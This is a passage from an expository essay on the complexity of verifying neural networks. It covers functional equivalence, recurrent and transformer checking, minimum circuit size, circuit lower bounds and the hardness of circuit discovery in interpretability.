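| 1, 4, 13 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5, 8, 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The output reaches 6 only because 2, 8 and 21 form a clique. Without the line 8–21, the graph would have no clique with all three colours, and the output would never exceed 5 on any real inputs. The spikes for points extend 1/8 to either side, and those for lines extend 1/4. If each input is less than 1/8 from a point, all three point terms are positive, and the sum of any two inputs is less than 1/4 from the sum of the corresponding points. The term for that pair is then positive only if the graph has a line between those points. So without a clique, at least one of the six terms is 0.

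Subtracting 5 gives a network with a positive output exactly when the graph has such a clique. Since the number of inputs equals the number of colours, a fixed-parameter tractable test for positive outputs would give a fixed-parameter tractable test for Clique. The 3-SAT construction cannot show this because it uses one input per variable, so it produces hard networks only when there are many inputs.

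As before, adding one more ReLU unit and a correct network turns this into a hardness result for functional equivalence. Froese and colleagues extend both results to deeper networks. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 3, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network computes a given function is coW[ℓ−2]-hard, where "co" means that yes and no answers are swapped, as in coNP. Approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is as hard as testing for a positive output.

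The hardness rises with depth because of how the W-hierarchy is defined. Its levels are based on the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are 1. The level is the largest number of large gates, meaning gates with three or more inputs, on any path through the circuit. In the network, k real inputs encode which k circuit inputs are 1, the first hidden layer decodes them, and each later layer computes one round of large ANDs or ORs.

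If the number of layers is unlimited, a single input is enough for NP-hardness. Suppose a formula has ten variables, z₀ to z₉, and the question is whether setting some three of them to true satisfies it. The input 473 can stand for z₄, z₇ and z₃. One hidden layer finds the hundreds digit by counting how many of the numbers 100, 200, …, 900 are no larger than the input. The next layers subtract the hundreds and find the other digits in the same way, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. An input like 473.5 may produce meaningless digits, but if no such choice of three variables satisfies the formula, the final part of the network never outputs a positive number, whatever real numbers it receives.

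### What the refutation of the ETH changed

Froese and colleagues also called listing regions "essentially optimal". They argued that, for any fixed number of layers, no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than d. They completed the paper in early September 2026. Their argument assumed the ETH, which OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the following month. The NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold because they never used the ETH.

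The claim of optimality may still be true even though the hypothesis that supported it has failed. As Lance Fortnow noted on the blog Computational Complexity, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The claim also always allowed for algorithms that reduce the exponent by a constant factor. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) cites a method based on fast matrix multiplication that finds cliques of k points in about n^(3k/4) time, instead of the n^k needed to try every set.

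If FPT (the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems) differs from W[1], W-hardness rules out an algorithm whose exponent stays the same as d grows. It does not rule out an exponent of √d, which the ETH did exclude. For a 2-layer network of width n = 100 with d = 20 inputs, n^d is 10⁴⁰, while n^√d is about a billion.

Szeider has proposed a replacement that would exclude them again. It concerns points arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns, and the problem of deciding whether there is a clique with one point from each row. Trying every choice takes about k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and he conjectures that no algorithm can reduce the exponent k log k by more than a constant factor. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, this again implies that the exponent for Clique must grow in proportion to k. Because the network in the clique construction has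 one input per colour, the same bound would then apply to testing networks for positive outputs. However, Szeider's hypothesis is only weeks old, and the ETH was refuted after 27 years. Three other well-known hypotheses about running times, 3SUM, APSP and Hyperclique, were also refuted in October and November 2026.

Molter examines how many of the old bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] alone. He collects a dozen from earlier work and proves seven new ones, mostly for graph problems such as colouring, finding separate paths and packing cycles. Each bound rules out only algorithms for which one can compute how large the problem must be before a given saving takes effect.

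One of the recovered bounds applies directly to networks whose inputs are bits. Cai and Juedes proved in 2003 that if FPT ≠ W[1], no such algorithm decides formulas with n variables and clauses of any length in time 2^o(n) times a polynomial, where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. The construction that builds a formula into a correct network also handles clauses of any length, using one ReLU unit per clause. Checking functional equivalence on d input bits in time 2^o(d) would therefore contradict the bound. In this sense, trying all 2^d inputs is close to the best possible, and the new 3-SAT algorithms do not change that.

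*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to an older conjecture instead. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is that no algorithm decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new 3-SAT algorithms are consistent with it. Under this hypothesis, many old bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the ETH ruled out solving Vertex Cover in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(k^0.99) times a polynomial. The construction for 3-SAT adds one unit per clause plus one more, so the hypothesis also implies that no algorithm can check functional equivalence of networks in time 2^(u^0.99) times a polynomial, where u is the total number of inputs and units.

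The new algorithms for 3-SAT do not help anyone check networks in practice. Their running time is 2 raised to a constant times n log log n / √(log n). With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, that exponent is 318 for 300 variables, so the algorithms would take longer than trying all 2³⁰⁰ assignments. For a million variables, the exponent is about 967,000. Using the actual constants, Szeider calculated that the savings begin only with formulas too long to store. Fortnow explains that the algorithms give nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of a formula that describes a ReLU network's arithmetic, which needs variables for the bits of every unit's value.

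### Networks that run repeatedly

A claim that a network adds numbers of any length is usually about a network that runs many times. For example, a recurrent network can read one pair of digits at each step and pass its state, a list of numbers, to the next step. Running it for t steps is the same as stacking t copies of it, so the number of steps acts like depth.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a very small case, a ReLU network of width 4 that takes in four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. The checker receives a box of possible starting points and a target box, and must decide whether any starting point ever leads to the target. The difficulty depends on the time limit:

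- With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if the checker's running time may grow polynomially with T itself.
- If T is written in binary, so that a million takes only 20 digits, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NEXP-complete problem, whether or not P equals NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always stops with the right answer.

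The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A single number has to store a whole stretch of tape. Bournez and colleagues use an older encoding in base 4, which writes the symbol 0 as the digit 1 and the symbol 1 as the digit 3. A number whose first digit is 1 then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 5/6 and 1. The formula 3 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 3 ReLU(x − 5/6) returns 0 throughout the lower range and 1 throughout the upper range, so two units can read the symbol. Ordinary binary digits would not work because they leave no gap between the ranges. The numbers 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal, and the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 there, but a ReLU network's output can only change continuously.

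Almost every point in a box has invalid digits in its expansion and so does not encode a tape. Such a point might still reach the target, which would invalidate the proof. To prevent this, one of the network's four numbers stays at 0 only while every digit read so far is valid, and the target requires that number to be 0.

Undecidability depends on exact arithmetic, because storing a longer tape requires more digits. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states.

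A checker can test whether a recurrent network correctly adds binary numbers of every length. The schoolbook method, working from right to left, has only two states, carrying 0 and carrying 1. The checker starts the network and the schoolbook method together and tries all four pairs of input bits. It records every new combination of network state and carry, and tries the four pairs again from each one until no new combination appears. If the outputs always agree, the network adds numbers of any length correctly. If the network's state consists of four 8-bit numbers, there are at most 2 × 2³² combinations, or about 8.6 billion, which a computer can go through. With 100 such numbers there could be 2⁸⁰¹ combinations, although the network may reach only a small fraction of them.

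### Transformers and inputs of any length

Through attention, each position in a transformer's input can draw on information from other positions, however far away, so the transformer does not have to compress what it has read into a state of fixed size. Bollig describes a two-layer transformer that recognises correctly nested brackets of any length. One number it computes indicates whether any prefix of the string has more closing than opening brackets, and another indicates whether the totals match. This transformer comes with a short explanation, but a checker generally has to work without one.

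Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a given transformer accepts any input. If it accepts none, it is functionally equivalent to the simplest possible specification, "always reject". They prove that the question is undecidable for transformers whose attention selects the highest-scoring positions and whose position information can grow without limit. It remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

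Realistic restrictions make the problem decidable, though still hard. If inputs are limited to n symbols, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against n, and NEXP-complete when n is written in binary. If the transformer stores every value in a fixed number of bits, its position information must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues use this to show that the problem is decidable even for inputs of unlimited length, but it is still NEXP-hard in this case.

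Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a simpler kind of transformer, in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete, even with fixed precision. This means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

The proof concerns grids of square tiles, where sides that touch must carry the same number. A tiling can record a computation, with each row showing the machine's memory one step after the row below. The transformer reads the grid row by row, and each tile comes with its column number in binary. The transformer checks each tile against its neighbour in the same row by attending to the previous tile, and against the tile below by attending to the most recent tile with the same column number. N bits can number 2^N columns, so a small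 transformer can check a computation that uses exponential memory.

One such computation counts as high as its memory allows. It yields transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. No test on inputs of feasible length could distinguish such a transformer from one that rejects everything. The difference does not matter to someone who will only use short inputs, so for them the relevant question is the one with a length limit.

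The complexity of deciding whether the transformer accepts any input drops to NEXP if every position attends only to earlier positions and chooses the earliest of those with the top score, instead of the most recent. But the problem can be undecidable even without position information. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves this for transformers that use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. The output of these transformers can depend only on how often each symbol occurs and which symbol comes last, but they can test whether those counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm solves in general.

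Verification tools for ordinary layered networks have improved over the past decade, but Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely beyond what these tools can handle. Their hardness proof relies on transformers that encode enormous counters, so they suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to check. It is unclear whether training can produce these compact counting transformers, and the experimental evidence so far is mixed.

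## What the theory of smallest circuits implies for verification

Checking functional equivalence requires a proposed algorithm. Researchers may also want to claim that no simpler algorithm computes the same function or, if they have failed to explain a network, that it has no simple explanation. Both claims are about every circuit that could compute the function. Theorists have studied the search for smallest circuits since the 1950s, and its difficulty depends on how the function is specified.

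### Full tables, partial tables and circuits

Nine AND gates can compute the AND of ten bits, and fewer gates cannot, because combining ten inputs two at a time takes at least nine steps.

A full truth table for this function lists the output for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide, given such a table and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates produces the table. MCSP is in NP because such a circuit is a certificate that can be checked quickly relative to the length of the table. Running a 12-gate circuit on every row, for example, takes 12,288 gate evaluations. Finding the circuit may take far longer. There are about 9 × 10²⁸ ways to list twelve AND, OR and NOT gates so that each takes its inputs from the ten bits and the earlier gates, and a machine that tried a billion billion lists a second would need almost 3,000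 years to try them all.

A partial table leaves some rows blank, and the circuit may output anything on those rows. This can make much smaller circuits possible. For example, if the table specifies only that ten 0s give 0 and ten 1s give 1, a circuit can output its first input bit, which takes no gates. Training data is also a partial table. Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition network on 30% of the pairs, so the other 70% of the rows were blank. A proposed circuit is still quick to check, so this problem is also in NP.

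The problem's input can also be a circuit or a formula (a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate), and the question becomes whether a smaller one computes the same function. An eleventh input bit adds one gate to the AND circuit but doubles its truth table to 2,048 rows. With 64 input bits, the circuit has 63 gates and the table has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. Trying every input therefore takes time roughly proportional to the length of the table but exponential in the length of the circuit. The difference matters only for larger functions, since a computer can make all 1,024 comparisons for ten bits in a moment. When the problem's input is a circuit, a smaller circuit is no longer a sufficient certificate, so the question is in Sigma-2, like the one about smaller networks, and nobody expects it to be in NP.

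A trained network resembles the circuit in this respect, since its weights are a short description of a long table.

| Input | Upper bound | Known hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth table, one output bit | NP | NP-hardness open |
| Full truth table, several output bits | NP | NP-hard under randomised reductions |
| Partial truth table | NP | NP-hard under randomised reductions |
| Formula | Sigma-2 | Sigma-2-complete |
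| ReLU network | Sigma-2, if weights have a bounded number of digits | coNP-hard; Sigma-2-completeness open |

### Finding a small circuit from a table

Whether MCSP is NP-complete has been an open question since Leonid Levin's founding work on NP-completeness in the early 1970s, as Ilango (2023) recounts in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*. Levin reportedly delayed publishing that work because he hoped to include a proof that MCSP is NP-complete. Soviet mathematicians had conjectured even earlier that no method of solving MCSP is much faster than trying all circuits, and someone once announced that this had been proved. A correct proof would have shown that P and NP differ before anyone had asked whether they do.

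In the March 2026 talk *XOR-SE in PTIME*, Jackman (2026) still described the NP-completeness of MCSP as unknown. AI systems settled many old problems in the field that autumn, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists no results on MCSP among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results that OpenAI had posted by 7 October.

MCSP has not been proved NP-hard, but there is good evidence that it is hard, because a fast algorithm for it would break standard cryptography. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but which nobody can efficiently distinguish from random functions without a secret key. A fast algorithm for MCSP would distinguish them, because the truth table of a pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a random table almost never does. Kabanets and Cai made this connection in *Circuit Minimization Problem* (2000), building on work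 by Razborov and Rudich.

Murray and Williams showed in 2015 that a proof that MCSP is NP-complete would also prove that EXP and ZPP are different classes. EXP contains the problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time, and ZPP contains those that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Nobody has managed to separate the two classes, which may be why nobody has found a proof that MCSP is NP-complete.

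Ilango considers his result the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete. He gives circuits an additional gate that computes a random function, and shows that satisfiability reduces to MCSP for these circuits. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, limit the form that a proof for ordinary circuits could take. They study a version that only requires distinguishing functions with small circuits from functions that need much larger ones. Under cryptographic assumptions, no reduction that also translates certificates, as most textbook reductions do, can show this version to be NP-complete. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) consider a similar version whose input describes the truth table indirectly instead of listing it. Assuming strong cryptography and a conjecture about the length of logical proofs, they show that this version is NP-hard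 and that no certificate-translating reduction could prove this.

Addition has several output bits. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira proved in 2020 that finding the smallest circuit for such functions, given their full tables, is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which may make random choices and fail with small probability.

Hirahara proved the same for partial tables in 2022. An earlier proof by Ilango assumed the ETH, which has since been refuted, but Hirahara's proof did not. Ilango's 2021 proof that finding the smallest formula for a full table is hard also assumed the ETH, as did *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which concerns circuits without NOT gates and appeared three months before the refutation.

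The older Satisfiability Hypothesis can replace the ETH in the proofs of many other bounds, but not easily in Ilango's result on partial tables. His reduction starts from a problem of arranging n objects and produces a table with 2^(cn) rows, for some constant c. Trying every arrangement takes about 2^(n log n) steps. The ETH ruled out anything much faster, and therefore any algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the length of the table. This argument depends on the factor of log n in the exponent, and, as Brunner and colleagues note, bounds based on the Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot capture a logarithmic factor there.

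Ilango's reduction does not extend directly to full tables. It relies on knowing exactly what the smallest circuits for the OR of n bits look like, and on the difficulty of deciding whether a partial table extends OR in a certain economical way. That decision is easy for a full table, so a proof would need to replace OR with a more complicated function whose smallest circuits are also fully understood. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman tried the exclusive OR of n bits in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, but found that the decision is easy for that function too.

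### Shrinking a formula or a network

Buchfuhrer and Umans proved that formula minimisation is Sigma-2-complete under reductions that may call the minimisation algorithm more than once. The problem is to decide, given a formula and a number s, whether an equivalent formula of size at most s exists.

Part of the reason is that minimising formulas is coNP-hard even for s = 0, where the question is whether a formula with no gates (a constant or a single variable) computes the same function as a given formula. To prove this, let φ be a 3-SAT formula in which each clause uses three different variables, let z be a new variable, and consider the formula "φ AND z". If φ is unsatisfiable, the constant 0 computes it. If φ is satisfiable, the output depends on z, so the only candidate is z itself. But some assignment violates a clause of φ, and on that assignment the output is 0 even when z is 1. So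 a formula with no gates suffices exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

The same idea works for ReLU networks. In the earlier construction for real inputs, based on Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a network scores the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, and an extra unit outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, its output ranges from 0 to 1, reaching both values. A network without hidden units computes a weighted sum plus a bias, which is bounded over all real inputs only if it is constant, so it can match this output only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a ReLU network's function can be computed without hidden units is therefore coNP-hard.

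Wurm uses a guess-and-check argument to place the minimisation of networks in Sigma-2. The argument assumes that if a smaller network exists, some smaller network has weights short enough to write down. Wurm measures size only by the number of units and does not bound the digits in the weights. The argument is sound if every weight has a limited number of digits, as on real hardware. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is also Sigma-2-complete.

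Deleting units may not lead to the smallest network, as in the earlier example of the seven-unit network for adding two bits. Wurm gives a simpler example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Deleting either unit or both changes the function. The smallest network has no hidden units and passes x straight to the output, so it is not a part of the original network.

Even deciding whether a particular set of units can be deleted without changing a network's function is as hard as deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent. Wurm combines two networks N and M into a larger one that computes the difference N(x) − M(x) in its last hidden layer and passes it to the output. With ReLU units, this takes one unit for positive differences and one for negative ones. Deleting both units makes the output 0 everywhere, which leaves the function unchanged exactly when N and M are equivalent.

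### Most functions need enormous circuits

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost every function needs a very large circuit, by comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits.

The truth table of a function of ten bits has 1,024 rows, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A circuit can be written as a list of gates in which each gate takes its inputs from the ten bits and the gates before it, and the last gate is the output. The first gate has 120 options: a NOT of any of the 10 bits, or an AND or an OR of any of 55 pairs (a bit may pair with itself). The second gate can also use the first gate's output, so it has 143 options, and the ninetieth has 9,999. Multiplying all ninety numbers gives about 6 × 10³⁰² lists. Adding unused gates to a smaller circuit turns it into one of these lists, so the count covers every circuit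 of up to 90 gates. These circuits compute fewer than one in 250,000 of all functions of ten bits.

For n input bits, the same calculation shows that most functions need around 2^n/n gates. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) makes this precise by showing that, for any α between 0 and 1, the functions with circuits of at most α · 2^n/n gates form a class of dimension α. Dimension here measures the share of the information in a truth table that is free to vary. For example, circuits with at most half of 2^n/n gates can compute roughly the square root of the total number of functions.

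Familiar algorithms compute some of the rare functions that have small circuits. If every kind of two-input gate is available, the schoolbook circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers has 317 gates, two for the lowest pair of bits and five for each of the other 63 pairs. A typical function of the same 128 input bits needs about 2.7 × 10³⁶ gates.

### Why lower bounds for particular functions are scarce

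Shannon's argument shows that most Boolean functions need many gates, but it does not identify a specific one that does. Proving that a particular function needs many gates requires ruling out every smaller circuit.

The main technique, gate elimination, is to fix one input bit at a time and count how many gates become unnecessary. For example, parity is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. In 1974 Schnorr showed that any circuit for parity has an input bit that, when fixed, makes at least three AND or OR gates unnecessary, not counting NOT gates. The remaining circuit computes parity, or its opposite, on n − 1 bits, so the argument repeats. Parity of n bits therefore needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, or 27 for ten bits, and the standard circuit has exactly that many.

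Gate elimination removes only a few gates for each input, so it yields bounds proportional to n. In 1984, Blum proved a bound of 3n for a specially designed function, with every kind of two-input gate allowed. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), Li and Yang reached only about 3.1n in 2022, and Mishra and Santhanam reported about 3.5n in 2026. For satisfiability, *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) establishes a bound of about 2.43n. If P and NP differ in the way most researchers expect, the number of gates satisfiability needs grows faster than any polynomial.

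The first bound that grows faster than n appeared in November 2026, in an OpenAI paper about multiplying matrices. It has the form n times a power of log n and applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI had not pointed it out. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a *New Scientist* report that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the proof. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits the Boolean circuit version to Weis and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability.

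The original proof was about more algebraic networks. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, used the proof-checking language Lean to confirm the step from these networks to ordinary circuits. The exponent of log n is still unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a gate count for any particular list length.

This progress surprised specialists. The same OpenAI paper proved that the number of operations needed to multiply n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any such lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Zamir suggested, as an illustration, that he might raise his odds of a proof about P and NP from 1% to 5%. Lance Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. He explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that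 Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails on problems like Clique.

Lower bounds for neural networks are weaker still. Sigmoid units replace the bend of a ReLU unit with a smooth S-shaped curve. The best earlier bound that *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites for networks of these units grows as n^(1/4), where n is the number of input bits. It applies to networks whose output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. For 10,000 input bits, the bound is 10 units, up to a constant factor.

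Bounds on gates do not transfer directly to units, because one unit can add up many bits at once. For example, the rising and falling function used earlier, t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), gives a small network for parity. Divide the sum of ten bits by 16 and apply t four times. The result is always the parity. If three bits are 1, the starting value is 3/16 and t gives 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 1. If six are 1, the starting value is 3/8 and t gives 3/4, 1/2, 1 and 0. This network has eight hidden units, while the smallest Boolean circuit has 27 gates. For 1,000 bits, the same method uses 20 hidden units, while the smallest circuit has 2,997 gates.

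### What follows for claims about a trained network

Suppose a researcher finds an algorithm in a network and claims that no simpler one computes the same function. A smaller circuit for the function can show that the claim is false, but there is usually no comparable evidence that it is true. For partial tables and tables with several output bits, the NP-hardness results make it very unlikely that every true claim of this kind has a short certificate, since unsatisfiable formulas would then have short certificates too, apart from some use of randomness. Nobody can yet draw this conclusion for full tables with one output bit, because the NP-hardness of MCSP is open. If the function is given as weights instead of a table, verifying the claim is harder still, because ruling out even one smaller candidate requires finding an input on which it differs from the network.

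Current lower bounds would rarely help with verification. For a function of 128 bits computed by a network with 10,000 units, even a bound of 3.5n gates, if it applied, would exclude only circuits with fewer than about 450 gates. It would be even less informative about smaller networks.

Proofs of minimum circuit size do exist for some functions. Schnorr's theorem gives one for parity, and Red'kin proved in 1981 that the schoolbook circuit for adding two n-bit numbers, with 5n − 3 gates, is the smallest possible. Exhaustive search can find the smallest circuits for very small functions. Knuth found them for every function of five bits, and none needs more than 12 gates. These results all measure simplicity by the number of gates for a fixed input length. An algorithm can have a shorter description or run faster on another kind of machine without having a smaller circuit, so Red'kin's theorem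 does not show that schoolbook addition is the simplest algorithm in every sense.

A failed search for a simple explanation is weak evidence that none exists. For example, one function pads a 30-bit input with zeros, encrypts it using the AES standard with a fixed secret key, and outputs one bit of the result. A circuit with a few tens of thousands of gates can compute this function, while a typical function of 30 bits needs about 36 million. Anyone with the key can write down the short algorithm, but no publicly known method would find it from the function's truth table, which has about a billion rows. If a network had somehow learned the table, an investigator could study the network for years and reasonably conclude that it had memorised random answers.

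A puzzling network does not necessarily implement a short algorithm. Hardness results show that searches can miss a short algorithm that exists, but Shannon's count shows that most functions have none. People train networks on tasks that are far from typical functions, so the count is little evidence of how often the functions they learn have short algorithms.

Checking a proposed algorithm can be easy even when finding the smallest circuit is hard. Given a full truth table, the checker runs the algorithm on each row and compares the answers. Testing modular addition on all 12,769 pairs is therefore easy, even though nobody may ever know the smallest circuit for it. With the formula "φ AND z", the only plausible gate-free candidate is the constant 0, which is easy to find but hard to check for equivalence. Checking a supplied algorithm against a network's weights is also hard in the worst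 case, because functional equivalence is coNP-hard, and that result would stand even if someone found a fast algorithm for MCSP.

The smallest circuit for a task can also be hard to read. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications, and each entry of the result is visibly a row times a column. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which is the minimum. One of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and the top left entry of the result combines four of the products, with terms that cancel. It is hard to see from the formulas that they multiply matrices. The smallest network for adding single bits also departs from the familiar AND, OR and NOT steps. Small circuits save gates by reusing intermediate values for several purposes, which makes it harder to give each part its own meaning.

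## Finding a small circuit inside a trained network

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks usually start from a trained network and look for a small part of it that produces the behaviour they want to explain, rather than searching through all possible circuits. This practice, called circuit discovery, relies on the idea that networks implement their abilities through small subsets of their units. Adolfi and colleagues call this idea the circuit hypothesis.

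### Keeping some units and switching off the rest

A researcher chooses which units to keep, switches off the others or replaces their outputs, and checks whether the network still gives the same output. If it does, the kept units are a sufficient subcircuit. Switching a unit off usually means setting its output to 0, which is called zero ablation. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output instead, and patching uses its output on another input.

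The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which units appear essential. Suppose a unit u always outputs 5, and so carries no information about the input, and the next unit computes ReLU(x + u − 5), which equals ReLU(x). Mean ablation leaves the output unchanged, but zero ablation turns it into ReLU(x − 5), which would suggest that u is essential. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that critics consider zero arbitrary because a unit may never output 0 in normal operation.

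A network's minimum subcircuit is the smallest part of it that is sufficient to compute the function. It can be much larger than the smallest circuit for the same function, which may use none of the network's units. For example, no part of the seven-unit network for adding two bits can be removed, so its minimum subcircuit has seven units, even though a different network needs only two. The number of candidate subcircuits is finite, but a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try one by one.

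### Searching on a single input

The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether some subcircuit with at most u units gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed subcircuit by running it once. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete by constructing a network that represents a graph.

The six-point graph from the earlier clique example has the lines 1–4, 1–13, 4–21, 2–8, 2–21 and 8–21. The corresponding network has 14 units, counting the input and output:

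- One input unit receives a single bit.
- Six point units copy the input.
- Six line units each compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the point units at the two ends of the line.
- One output unit adds up the line units, subtracts 2, and returns 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise.

When the input is 1, each of the six line units outputs 1. The output unit subtracts 2 from their sum, leaving 4, and the network returns 1. A subcircuit that also returns 1 needs at least three active line units, and a line unit is active only if the subcircuit includes both of its points. Any three lines touch at least four points unless they form a triangle, as the lines between 2, 8 and 21 do. The minimum subcircuit therefore has eight units: three points, three lines, the input and the output. Without the line 8–21, the graph would have no triangle, and the minimum would be nine. Deciding whether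 eight units suffice is therefore the same as deciding whether the graph contains a triangle, which is a clique of three points. Changing the number subtracted at the output extends this to cliques of any size.

This network just copies its input, returning 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. The smallest circuit for that function has no gates. The only difficulty is finding the best subset of the network's existing units.

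The network also has only two hidden layers, one input, one output, and weights of 0 and 1. Only the output bias and the size of the subcircuit depend on the size of the clique. Circuit discovery is therefore W[1]-hard, so keeping all of these quantities small does not make it tractable if, as researchers believe, Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. Limiting the total number of units helps, but only because it limits the number of subsets to try.

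Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, under standard assumptions. No polynomial-time algorithm always finds a subcircuit within a fixed number of units of the minimum. There is also no family of such algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, however small. The problem remains hard even for algorithms that may occasionally fail or run slowly. The result about percentages does not by itself rule out an algorithm whose subcircuits are never more than, say, ten times the minimum size.

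Heuristic search might still work well if a network has many sufficient subcircuits, but counting them is #P-complete for a single input. Problems in #P involve counting the certificates of an NP problem, and Toda's theorem implies that a fast algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in Sigma-2.

Because the search on a single input is NP-complete, a program can translate it into a satisfiability problem and pass it to a SAT solver, which may be fast on the cases that arise in practice.

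### Why covering every input is harder

The claim that a subcircuit computes addition means that it does so on every input. Deciding whether some subcircuit of bounded size matches the network on all inputs is Sigma-2-complete, one level above the single-input problem. A proposed subcircuit is no longer enough to prove that a match exists, because checking it requires ruling out an error on every input.

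For example, suppose a network has three input bits and ten hidden units. Eight of the units come from the earlier table of clauses, and each outputs 1 on a different input. The other two are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(1 − x₁). The network returns 1 if any hidden unit is positive, so it always returns 1. On any single input, exactly two hidden units are active, and either is enough to make the network return 1. The smallest set of units that covers all eight inputs is the pair ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(1 − x₁).

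This is easy to verify with three bits. With 300 bits and 1,000 units that each respond to a pattern of three bits, a chosen set of units covers every input only if every input matches at least one of their patterns. Checking this is coNP-complete, because an input that matches none of the patterns is a satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula. Finding the smallest set that covers every input is Minimum DNF Tautology, a Sigma-2-complete problem and one of those Adolfi and colleagues use in their proofs. The extra difficulty appears only when there are many possible inputs. The graph network has one input bit, so each of its subcircuits can be tested with two runs.

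Sufficiency is one of several properties that researchers look for, and most of the others are hard to determine too.

| Question | On given inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u units suffice? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Can removing at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most u units with values from another input reproduce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
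| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Can k units include at least one from every sufficient subcircuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many subcircuits suffice? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The fourth question, about redundancy, becomes manageable when the chosen group is small. If the group has 20 units, a checker can remove each of its roughly one million subsets in turn and run the network on the given input.

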